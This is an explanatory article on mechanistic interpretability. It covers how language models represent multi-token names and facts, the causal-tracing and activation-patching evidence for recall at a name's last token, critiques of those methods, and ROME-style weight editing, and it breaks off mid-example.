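# Where language models represent facts and properties that span several tokens

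## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a few characters. Most names, phone numbers, email addresses and quantities take up several tokens. One question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, is where in the sequence a model represents that several tokens together name a tower in Seattle or make up a phone number. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence that a model retrieves facts about a named thing at the last token of its name. Their finding does not establish where a model represents a quantity, or a phone number about which it has no facts to retrieve.

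### Tokens, positions and hidden states

Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training, typically with byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that derives the vocabulary from a body of text. The resulting tokens often don't match units of meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give an example from Llama-2-7b, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so neither "north" nor "east" appears as a token. Capitalization also affects the split, with "Hawaii" becoming two tokens and "hawaii" four. A span is a run of neighbouring tokens that belong together, like the four pieces of "northeastern" or the digits of a phone number.

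Meng and colleagues use prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should continue with "Seattle". This prompt has seven tokens if "Needle" is split as Feucht and colleagues show. A token's position is its place in the sequence.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | Space | Need | le | is | in | downtown |

At every position the model computes one vector, a long list of numbers, per layer. That vector is the hidden state. In the Pythia models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied, it has between 512 and 4,096 entries, and the models have between 6 and 32 layers. Before the first layer the hidden state is just a learned vector for the token plus, in GPT-2, a vector for the position. Each layer then adds two things to it. With *h* for the hidden state, *l* for the layer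 and *i* for the position, the layer equation of Meng and colleagues amounts to:

$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + a_{l,i} + m_{l,i}$$

Here *a* depends on the previous layer's hidden states up to and including position *i*:

$$a_{l,i} = \mathrm{Attention}_l\left(h_{l-1,1},\; \ldots,\; h_{l-1,i}\right)$$

And *m* depends on the sum of *a* and the position's own previous state, with *U* and *V* for two matrices of learned weights:

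$$m_{l,i} = V_l\,\sigma\left(U_l\,\gamma\left(h_{l-1,i} + a_{l,i}\right)\right)$$

The term *a* comes from attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. At "le", attention mixes information from positions 1 to 4, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain. The list of hidden states inside the brackets stops at *i* because a restriction called the causal mask blocks information from later positions.

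The term *m* comes from the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. It takes the vector at "le", including anything attention has just added, and rescales it (γ). It then multiplies the vector by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function (σ) to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons.

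The model can therefore combine the pieces of a name in two steps. Attention brings some information about "Space" and "Need" to position 4, and the MLP can then respond to the combination. Some models, such as Pythia, compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, as a result, Pythia's first MLP depends only on the current token. In such a model, the second layer's MLP is the earliest that could respond to "Space Needle" as a unit.

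After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position (position 7, "downtown", in the example) into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The model can favour "Seattle" only if information about the Space Needle reaches that position.

### Features and probes

Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise, though they note that the field has not agreed on a definition. Examples are "this text is in French" and "this token ends a phone number". Many researchers expect a feature to correspond to a direction in the space of hidden states, with the hidden state's component along that direction giving the feature's strength. The argument for this is mostly that directions are easy to decode. The network's layers consist largely of linear algebra, so a later layer can read a direction with a single projection,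 whereas a more complicated encoding would need extra parameters. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues still called the empirical evidence for this view slim.

Researchers usually look for a feature with a probe. They label texts for a property, record the model's internal vectors, and train a small classifier or regression, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe succeeds on texts outside its training set, the vector contains information about the property.

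Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, warn that probes detect correlations and may not find variables that the network uses. A probe may read "Seattle" from the hidden state at "le" even if no later computation uses it. A probe may also combine features that the model represents separately, which is a particular problem for spans. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". A probe trained on the sum of the two could appear to find a "red triangle" feature that the model never computed. Similarly, a hidden state might hold "the current token is *le*" and "*Space* came shortly before" as separate items, and a probe could combine them.

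### Three roles of a span

A span may be text the model has read, such as a phone number in the middle of an email. The question is then whether any hidden state marks it as a phone number, and if so, at which digit.

A span may also name a subject that the model recalls a fact about. Work on factual recall breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Researchers want to find the position at which "Seattle" first becomes available. The prompt contains all of the name's tokens but not the city, so the model has to supply the city from its weights.

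The model's answer may also span several tokens. "Seattle" doesn't show this difficulty because it is a single token. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the prompt "A famous landmark in Paris is", to which the model might respond with "Eiffel Tower" in four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". The model outputs one token, appends it to the text, and computes the next. The hidden state at "is" may already encode the whole landmark, which late layers then convert into tokens. Or it may only favour "E", and the rest follows because "E", "iff" is the start of a familiar string. Both routes give the same output, and the paper notes that it is hard to distinguish the neurons involved in one from those involved in the other.

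The same phone number can have any of these roles, depending on whether it merely appears in the prompt, the user asks whose it is, or the user asks for it. A result about names as subjects may not hold for strings that the model only reads or has to write.

Subjects require a further distinction between the last subject token ("le", position 4) and the last prompt token ("downtown", position 7). The model computes its prediction from the hidden state at the last prompt token, so if recall happens at the last subject token, something must then carry the result across three positions. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state at "le" contains no information about "is in downtown", so a model that looks up facts at "le" has to do so without information about whether the city, the height or the architect is needed.

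Word order can blur this distinction. In "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", the relation comes before the name, so the state at "le", the name's last token, can already reflect it. When a prompt ends with the name, the name's last token is also the prompt's last token, and no experiment on that prompt can separate the two positions.

### What the causal mask implies, and what it leaves open

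Feucht and colleagues suggest that models may gather information about an entity at the end of its name because the earlier words are ambiguous. "Space" could begin "Space Jam" or "Space Station" as well as "Space Needle", so there is no basis for adding anything about Seattle until "Needle" has appeared. The model cannot then add that information to earlier positions, since the hidden state at position 2 never receives information from position 3 or 4, however many layers the model has.

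The argument is exact, and a short induction over the layers proves it. At the start, the hidden state at position *i* depends only on token *i* and its place. Suppose that after some layer every hidden state depends only on tokens up to its own position. The next layer's attention at *i* draws on states 1 to *i*, and its MLP uses only the result, so the same still holds one layer up. Two texts that agree up to position *i* therefore have identical hidden states at *i* in every layer, whatever comes afterwards. "The Space Needle" and "The Space Station" share one vector at "Space", and no probe can return two different answers for the same vector. The most that anyone could recover there is a probability,

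$$P(\text{property} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i),$$

where the *x* are the tokens so far. So when a property depends on every token of a span, the model cannot represent it with certainty before the last one.

Some properties can't be determined even at the last token of a span, because they depend on whether the span ends there. "New York" and "New York Times" have the same hidden state at "York", and ten digits may turn out to be the first ten of twelve. The model may need the following token, such as a space, a comma or another digit, to determine these properties.

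The causal mask limits how early a fact or property that spans several tokens can be determined with certainty, but it does not require models to combine the tokens' information at the last token. Several arrangements are possible within that limit.

A model may represent a good guess at a name before reaching its last token. Feucht and colleagues note in a footnote that after "The", "E" and "iff", it may already be clear that the text refers to the Eiffel Tower, even though "el" and "Tower" are still to come. How early this happens depends on how common the name is and on the context. In an article about the Seattle skyline, "Space" alone may be nearly enough to identify the Space Needle.

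The model may instead combine the tokens later. Attention at "is", "in" and "downtown" can read from "Space", "Need" and "le" directly, so a model could leave the three tokens uncombined until the last prompt token. It could also never combine them in one vector. For example, one position might hold what the first digits of a phone number imply, such as a region, and another position might hold the rest, with later attention reading from both.

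One reason to expect the last token anyway is that a result computed once at "le" is available to every later position, while a result computed at "downtown" is available only from there on. But this is a guess about what training favours, and checking it takes experiments.

The mask hides later tokens, but it doesn't stop a model from representing a whole answer before writing it, because the answer depends on the prompt, which is already there. In "A famous landmark in Paris is", for example, the hidden state at "is" could encode all of "Eiffel Tower" before the model writes the first token. When the model is reading a span instead, the early tokens let it only guess at the whole.

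### Shared weights and located lookups

Each layer of the model applies the same learned MLP and attention parameters at every token, so the common claim that a fact is "stored at" the last token of a name cannot be literally true. In the equations above, the hidden states are indexed by position and layer, but the two MLP matrices are indexed only by layer. The model therefore multiplies by the same matrices at "The", "le" and "downtown". GPT-2 does have a learned table with one vector per position, but each vector encodes only the position and is the same whatever token appears there.

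The input differs from position to position. Suppose the MLP in some middle layer turns a vector that encodes "Space Needle" into one that encodes "Seattle". That mapping is available at all seven positions, and it takes effect wherever a hidden state resembles the encoding of "Space Needle". No hidden state at "The" does, but one at "le" may if earlier layers have put the name together there. The MLP could also perform this lookup at "downtown" if attention first delivered a full encoding of the name there.

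We therefore need to find both the layers whose weights hold the association and the position at which the model uses it on a given prompt. Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the MLPs of certain middle layers store facts, and that the model recalls them while processing the subject's last token. An experiment can confirm one of these claims and leave the other in doubt.

### Where the question arose

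The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised several versions of the question in January 2023, in one instalment of a list of open problems. He suggested looking for features for phone numbers, years, dates and country codes, and checking candidates against a regular expression (a formal pattern for matching text). He did not say at which digit a phone-number feature should appear. He also suggested looking for the indentation level of a line of code and the depth of bracket nesting, which he rated as harder because they are categorical or numeric. An on-or-off detector cannot represent these, because the model has to keep track of a value.

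Another item is to find the longest n-gram, or run of *n* tokens, that a model seems to represent. Nanda added the condition that the neuron should respond to the first token of the run, so that its activation falls if that token is missing. This is stricter than it looks, because a detector can identify a long string from only some of its tokens. Nanda observed that a neuron that seems to detect "Eiffel Tower" might need only "E", "iff" and "Tower", and not "el".

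The 2023 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, which Nanda also co-authored, comes closer to the question of position but treats it as a practical problem in building datasets. A probe needs one vector per example, but a feature that belongs to several tokens supplies several. If the relevant neuron fired on all the tokens, any of them would do. But it may fire only under narrower conditions that nobody can know in advance, and the paper's footnote on this point cites the finding about the last token of a subject. Gurnee and colleagues suggest taking the mean or the maximum over the span, though a mean over a French sentence cannot distinguish a feature for French from a feature for French nouns.

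They chose which tokens to use case by case. For the language of a passage they averaged over the tokens, and for two-word compounds such as "social security" they recorded only the last token. For people they used the surname tokens, to weaken the link between first names and properties like gender. These choices are sensible, but they fix the position in advance, so the results cannot show whether the information was also present elsewhere.

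The researchers had a similar reservation about numeric properties. All the features in the paper are yes-or-no properties, or categories converted into them, and the researchers were "not confident" that their insights would carry over to continuous features or to cleverly encoded categories. They expected trouble because a network often has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap and features leak into one another. A threshold can filter out a small leak when the feature is yes-or-no, but when it is continuous, a small true value and a leak from another feature can look the same.

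## How causal tracing locates recall at a position

To find where GPT-2 recalls facts, Meng and colleagues intervened on the model while it was running rather than training a probe. They corrupted its information about the subject, restored one hidden state at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered. They call this causal tracing. It is a form of activation patching, the general technique of copying an internal vector from one run of a model into another.

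### The three runs

Causal tracing runs a model on the same prompt under three conditions. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (an embedding is the vector that enters the first layer). If the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", the words "is in the city of" are still intact, so the model can predict that a city should follow, but it has lost most of the information that identified the building. The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the researchers replace the hidden state at one chosen position and layer with the one saved from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest as usual.

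The noise comes from a Gaussian distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the model's token embeddings, σ:

$$h_{0,i} \leftarrow h_{0,i} + \epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\, (3\sigma)^2 I\right) \quad \text{for every subject position } i$$

The factor of three is a practical choice. Meng and colleagues found that noise of only one standard deviation changed the model's answers very little, which left almost nothing to restore. They repeated the procedure ten times for each prompt, with fresh noise each time.

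Let *P(o)* be the probability of the correct answer *o* in the clean run, *P\*(o)* its probability in the corrupted run, and *P\*(o | clean h)* its probability when one clean hidden state is back in place. The total effect is the damage that the noise does:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect of the hidden state at layer *l* and position *i* is the part of the damage that restoring this one state undoes:

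$$\mathrm{IE}_{l,i} = P_*\left(o \mid \text{clean } h_{l,i}\right) - P_*(o)$$

The word "indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it describes a cause's influence through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the subject, the intermediate variable is a hidden state, and the outcome is the answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports the probabilities for the Space Needle prompt. Adding noise to the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 in the clean run to 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one state at "le" raised the probability to 0.5 (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the total.

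Hase and colleagues use this fraction in their analysis instead of the raw difference. If the clean probability of an answer is 0.9, restoring a state can add almost 90 percentage points, but if it is 0.05, restoring a state will rarely add more than five. An average of raw differences over many facts therefore mostly describes the facts that the model is confident about.

A full trace repeats the restored run for each combination of position and layer. This prompt has nine tokens, so a model with 28 layers requires 252 restored runs per noise sample.

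### What a trace can distinguish

The last layer's entries in this grid are known in advance. Restoring that layer's state at the last prompt token always recovers the answer completely, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Restoring it at any earlier position has no effect, because no later layer uses it. The informative entries are therefore in the earlier layers.

If a model combined "Space", "Need" and "le" only at the last prompt token, restoring the state at "le" would give it one clean piece of the name and two noisy ones, so the probability of "Seattle" should recover only slightly. If the model instead combines the pieces at "le", restoring a single middle-layer state there can supply the whole name, even though "Space" and "Need" remain noisy. A strong effect at the last subject token is therefore evidence that the model has combined the name there. A weak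 effect at "Space" is less informative, because the causal mask prevents that position from holding the full name.

A strong effect at "le" in the basic trace does not show that the model has recalled Seattle by that layer. A state that encoded only the subject's identity, "this is the Space Needle", might restore the answer just as well, because later layers could still look up the city.

### The result in GPT-2 XL

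Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. To limit the set to facts the model could recall, they let it continue each prompt and kept those where the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. The average probability of the correct token was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

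Meng and colleagues found large indirect effects in two regions of the grid, which they call the early site and the late site. The late site, which they describe as unsurprising, was in the last layers at the last prompt token, where the model is about to answer. The early site was in the middle layers at the last subject token. Restoring the single hidden state at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the total effect.

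The paper's appendix gives a different figure for what seems to be the same measurement: restoring the layer-15 state raises the average score to 15.0%, a gain of about 6.5 points. The appendix also reports 15.0% for restoring MLP outputs, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. By either figure, restoring one vector among several hundred recovers between a third and a half of the score lost to the noise. The best layer also differs between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective state at the last subject token for each fact separately, the average score rose to 19.5%, or about 60% of the total effect, though choosing the maximum each time biases this figure upward somewhat.

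They then tested which part of the layer was responsible. Restoring the MLP or attention output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored one type of output across ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, in a window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. At the last prompt token, attention mattered more. Restoring its outputs in the best window, centred on layer 32, raised the score by about eight points to 16.5%. This is consistent with MLPs retrieving facts at the end of the name and attention later carrying them to the end of the prompt.

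### Severing the MLPs

Another experiment addresses the ambiguity between identifying the subject and recalling a fact about it. Meng and colleagues first recorded what each MLP at the last subject token put out in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that position, as before, but forced the MLPs there to keep giving their recorded, corrupted outputs. With *m\** for a recorded output, the state in each layer *l* above the restored one becomes:

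$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + a_{l,i} + m^*_{l,i}$$

The clean state still passes to higher layers because each layer adds to it, and attention at later positions can still use it. But the MLPs at the last subject token can no longer respond to it.

If a restored state already contains the recalled fact, severing the MLPs should make little difference. If it contains only the subject's identity, and MLPs in higher layers at that position recall the fact, severing them should stop the restoration from working. With the MLPs severed, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention instead produced no such transition. So somewhere in the middle layers, the MLPs at the last subject token turn a description of the subject into something that later positions can use to produce the answer.

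Part of the lost effect could come from interference. The frozen MLPs still add outputs computed from the noisy subject, and these may interfere with the restored clean state as well as failing to build on it. A state restored at a higher layer has fewer corrupted outputs added to it, so interference too would tend to do more damage at lower layers. It would have to be specific to the MLPs, however, since freezing attention outputs did not produce the same pattern.

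### Names whose last token does not decide

The early site comes from an average over 1,000 facts, and the appendix includes individual traces that look different. For a sentence about the file system NTFS, an acronym, the decisive MLP outputs are at the last letter, which matches the average. In a very similar sentence about Windows Media Player, they are at the first word, "Windows", and some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". The first word is also decisive for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric ("Mitsubishi") and the place where Madame de Montesson died ("Madame"). In one of these last two cases, restoring the last token's state lowered the probability of the correct answer.

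In all three names, an early token is enough to answer the question. Someone who has read only "Windows" can say that the manufacturer is Microsoft, and "Mitsubishi" suggests Tokyo whatever follows it. "Madame" doesn't identify a person, but it makes a French place of death likely. The causal mask allows the model to use a shorter string that happens to predict the answer. These cases are therefore consistent with the idea that a model recalls a fact once it has enough of the name, but they contradict the simpler rule that recall always happens at the last token.

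In other traces, no position within the subject matters much. In one prompt about a musician, the model seems to rely mainly on the word "performing" to guess correctly that the person plays the piano. Meng and colleagues present these traces as examples and do not count how many of the 1,000 facts show each pattern.

Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts more systematically, though by layer and not by position. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and took the largest effect at any token for each layer. The averaged traces suggest a peak in layers 4 to 9, but many facts peaked outside that range, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The researchers' main aim was to show that these peaks do not predict which layer is best to edit. For position too, a sharp peak in an average can occur even when individual facts vary widely.

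### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

If restoring a state brings back the answer, that state is sufficient: the model can reach the answer with it clean and most of the other information about the subject damaged. This does not show that the model depends on the state in ordinary use. A model might have two routes to "Seattle", one through a combined representation at "le" and another in which the last prompt token reads the pieces directly. Restoring "le" would make the first route usable again and produce a strong effect, even if the model normally relied mostly on the second.

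To test whether the state at "le" is necessary, researchers must reverse the experiment by starting from a clean run, damaging only that state, and seeing whether the answer disappears. Severing the MLPs is a partial test. It shows that the restored low-layer states depend on the MLPs at that position, but it takes place inside a corrupted run, where noise has already weakened the alternatives.

The last subject token is also the last token that the researchers corrupt, so restoring it might work well just because the tokens after it have no added noise. Meng and colleagues checked this by also adding noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, because the model had also lost part of the relation, but the largest effect was still at the last subject token.

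### How the choice of corruption and metric changes the picture

Models never encounter noisy embeddings in training, so their hidden states in the corrupted run may be unlike any that text produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise with symmetric token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens. For example, this method would replace "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt is then ordinary text whose answer is Rome, and researchers look for states that change the answer from Rome to Paris.

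The two methods measure slightly different things. Noise removes nearly everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark. Replacing the subject with another leaves in place whatever the two share, so restoring a state that carries only shared information has no effect.

Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts and restored MLP outputs at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. When they corrupted prompts with noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had, but the peak was hardly visible when they replaced tokens instead. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. They do not conclude that noise produces illusory results, and they point out that on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the effects were more concentrated with token replacement. But the sharp MLP peak in the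 original traces evidently depends partly on the method of corruption.

Zhang and Nanda also found some evidence that noise disrupts a model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. They used a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a few attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, which copy the correct name to the output. In clean runs, these heads direct 0.58 of their attention to that name. After token replacement, they behave the same way with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer this choice. On a scale where 1 means complete recovery, the score was 1.04 after replacement and 0.49 after noise.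 They call this evidence tentative, and factual recall may not break in the same way, but it shows that restoring the right component can fail when noise has damaged others.

How recovery is measured affects position more directly. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. The alternative is the logit difference, which is the score the model gives the correct answer minus the score it gives a wrong one, before it converts scores into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position and summed the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

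| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has a clearly larger effect than the other tokens under both noise and replacement corruption when effects are measured by probability. If logit difference is used instead, that lead nearly disappears under replacement, and under noise the middle tokens' effects add up to more than the last subject token's.

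A simple case shows how this can happen. If a model is choosing between only two answers, the probability of the correct one depends on the logit difference *d* as follows:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose corruption lowers *d* to −6, a probability of 0.2%. Restoring one state raises *d* by 3, and restoring a different one instead raises it by 6. Measured by logit difference, the second state matters twice as much. But the first restoration raises the probability to only 4.7%, while the second raises it to 50%, so measured by probability the second state appears to matter eleven times as much. Measuring by probability therefore favours states that complete the recovery on their own and makes states that achieve half of it easy to miss.

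A researcher who wants to know where a single vector stands in for the whole name has some reason to use probability, since partial contributions don't matter for that question. But a dark patch at the last subject token doesn't show that the middle tokens contribute nothing. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference in general, partly because a probability cannot fall below zero. If corruption has already brought the probability close to zero, measuring it will miss components that work against the correct answer.

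Restoring windows of several layers causes a further distortion. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighbouring MLP layers jointly with the sum of their individual effects. In the original setting, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the peak from the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak, at layer 15. Restoring a window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, which would be an artefact of the method. The layers may also work together on a computation that none can do alone. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so a windowed result applies to the window as a whole and not to the layer at its centre.

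This criticism applies to the comparison between MLPs and attention, which depends on ten-layer windows, but not to the 8.7 points at the last subject token, which Meng and colleagues obtained by restoring a single hidden state. In that respect, the evidence for the position is firmer than the evidence for the MLPs.

### Replications in other models

Causal tracing requires access to a model's hidden states, so outside researchers can apply it only to models with published weights. Meng and colleagues repeated it on smaller versions of GPT-2 and on two models from the EleutherAI research group, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In all of them, restoring states at the last subject token had a strong effect and MLPs played a large role, but the effect peaked at different layers. In GPT-NeoX, restoring states at earlier subject tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer.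 Attention in the first layers at the last subject token also mattered more in the EleutherAI models than in GPT-2 XL.

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) examined that last difference while developing MEMIT, a method for editing many facts at once. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J, again with ten samples of noise for each, then severed the attention layers and the MLPs at the last subject token in separate experiments. Severing attention left the effects almost unchanged, while severing the MLPs changed them substantially, though less after layer 8. They therefore chose layers 3 to 8 as the ones that matter for recall. They think the early attention effect reflects GPT-J recognising the tokens of a name as a unit, which has to happen before any MLP can look up a fact about it.

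In the widest comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 correctly answered facts in each of 17 models. These were GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models, along with DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its R1 model. All the families had an early site at the last subject token, but they differed in which part of the layer produced it. In GPT and LLaMA models it was mainly the early MLPs, whereas in Qwen models and Qwen-based distillations, early attention had a large effect as well.

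Choe and colleagues' severing test is evidence against their conclusion that Qwen models store facts largely in attention. For each model, they severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss after severing attention | Loss after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
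| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing is a poor test of attention, because information can travel around a blocked attention layer by other paths. They therefore ran a knockout experiment, which is also closer to a test of necessity. In a run without noise, they set the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the model's top 50 output tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Knocking out early attention lowered this count substantially in the Qwen models. But LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved like a Qwen model in this test, and one DeepSeek distillation gave inconsistent results. Setting outputs to zero also puts a model in an unnatural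 state, much as noise does.

Meng and colleagues' explanation for GPT-J could apply here too. If early attention in Qwen assembles the name and the MLPs then retrieve the fact, restoring either would help recall, and knocking out either would harm it. Choe and colleagues tested this explanation by tracing 100 prompts with single-token subjects, which need no assembly. The difference between the families remained, which counts against the explanation, though attention at a single-token name may still collect useful information from the words before it. Choe and colleagues also compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these accounted for the difference.

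When the subject was a single token, the token immediately after it had a larger effect in all the models than it did with longer names. Choe and colleagues suggest that a single token gives the model too little room to accumulate knowledge, so the process continues on the next token. Alternatively, the model may need the next token to determine whether the name is complete.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that have no causal mask. These models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps. Every position can attend to every other, so the hidden state at "Space" can contain information about "Needle", and the model could combine the name at its first token. Park and Jo traced two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and two conventional models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the same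 noise as Meng and colleagues and expressed each indirect effect as a fraction of the total effect.

In all four models, Park and Jo found an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. Dream may have inherited this from Qwen2.5, since its developers started from that model's weights. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so its result is stronger evidence that the causal mask is not the only reason models use the last token. The mask may still contribute, because the peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, even among facts for which the models had similar clean probabilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, Park and Jo saw an early attention effect but found it secondary, which differs in emphasis from the result of Choe and colleagues.

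Many recent models, including some in the Qwen3 series, replace each MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which the layer selects a few for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) traced two such models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They added noise to the subject and measured recovery by logit difference. In Qwen3, where each layer selects 8 of 128 experts, restoring a single expert's output in layer 44 recovered about half as much as restoring the layer's whole expert output. In Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8, no single expert stood out, but restoring the selected pair recovered more than restoring other pairs. Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last prompt token, which is the late site, so their experiment does not test whether mixture-of-experts models also recall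 facts at the end of the subject's name.

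## What editing the weights shows

Meng and colleagues used an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test their proposal that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last subject token. Unlike causal tracing, ROME changes the model's weights. If the proposal is right, changing how one such MLP responds to "Space Needle" should make the model place the tower in another city, however the question is worded, without changing where it places other buildings.

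### The MLP's output matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat the second of an MLP's two matrices, the output matrix, as a linear associative memory, a model of storage from 1972. In such a memory, a single matrix *W* stores many pairs of vectors, each made up of a key *k* and a value *v*, and multiplying *W* by a key gives approximately the matching value. In ROME, the key is the vector of neuron activations that the output matrix receives, and it encodes the subject. The value is the MLP's output, which encodes the information the model has stored about that subject.

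The best matrix for a given set of pairs is the one that minimises the total squared error:

$$\sum_{j} \left\| W k_j - v_j \right\|^2$$

Meng and colleagues assume that training has already brought the output matrix to such a minimum. This is an idealisation, because training never gives the model a list of keys and values, and researchers cannot extract one from the trained model.

### How ROME writes a fact

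To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes the key. It runs the model on short texts that end with "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations in layer 18 at the name's last token. The texts begin with random words because these activations also depend on what comes before the name. (The paper's main text mentions 50 such openings, but its appendix mentions 20.) Nothing follows the name in these texts, so the key is the same whether the edit concerns the tower's city or its architect.

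In the second step, ROME uses gradient descent to find the value, a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. The objective also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. This search changes no weights, and it doesn't require knowing how the model encodes Paris, because any vector that produces the answer "Paris" works.

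The last step inserts the pair. ROME looks for a new matrix that keeps the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible while mapping the new key exactly to the new value. With *k\** and *v\** for the new pair, the solution is:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T} k_*}, \qquad C = \sum_j k_j k_j^{T}$$

At the original minimum, *WC* equals the sum of all the products *v k*ᵀ. The exact constraint adds one term, so *ŴC* equals the same sum plus Λ*k\**ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k\**ᵀ, and multiplying by the inverse of *C* gives the update. The condition *Ŵk\** = *v\** then determines Λ.

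The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired output and the matrix's current output. The row vector (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ determines how much of the correction any other key receives. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

The formula needs only *C*, not the individual old keys, and the scale of *C* cancels out. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 activation vectors, which they recorded at all kinds of tokens, not just names, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. Once *C* is computed, one edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

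### A worked update

A memory with two-dimensional keys shows what *C* does. Let the Eiffel Tower have the key (1, 0) and the Space Needle the key (1, 1). The keys overlap, as those of two landmarks might. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number, 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 3 for the Space Needle. The matrix *W* = (1, 2) stores both pairs exactly. From the two keys,

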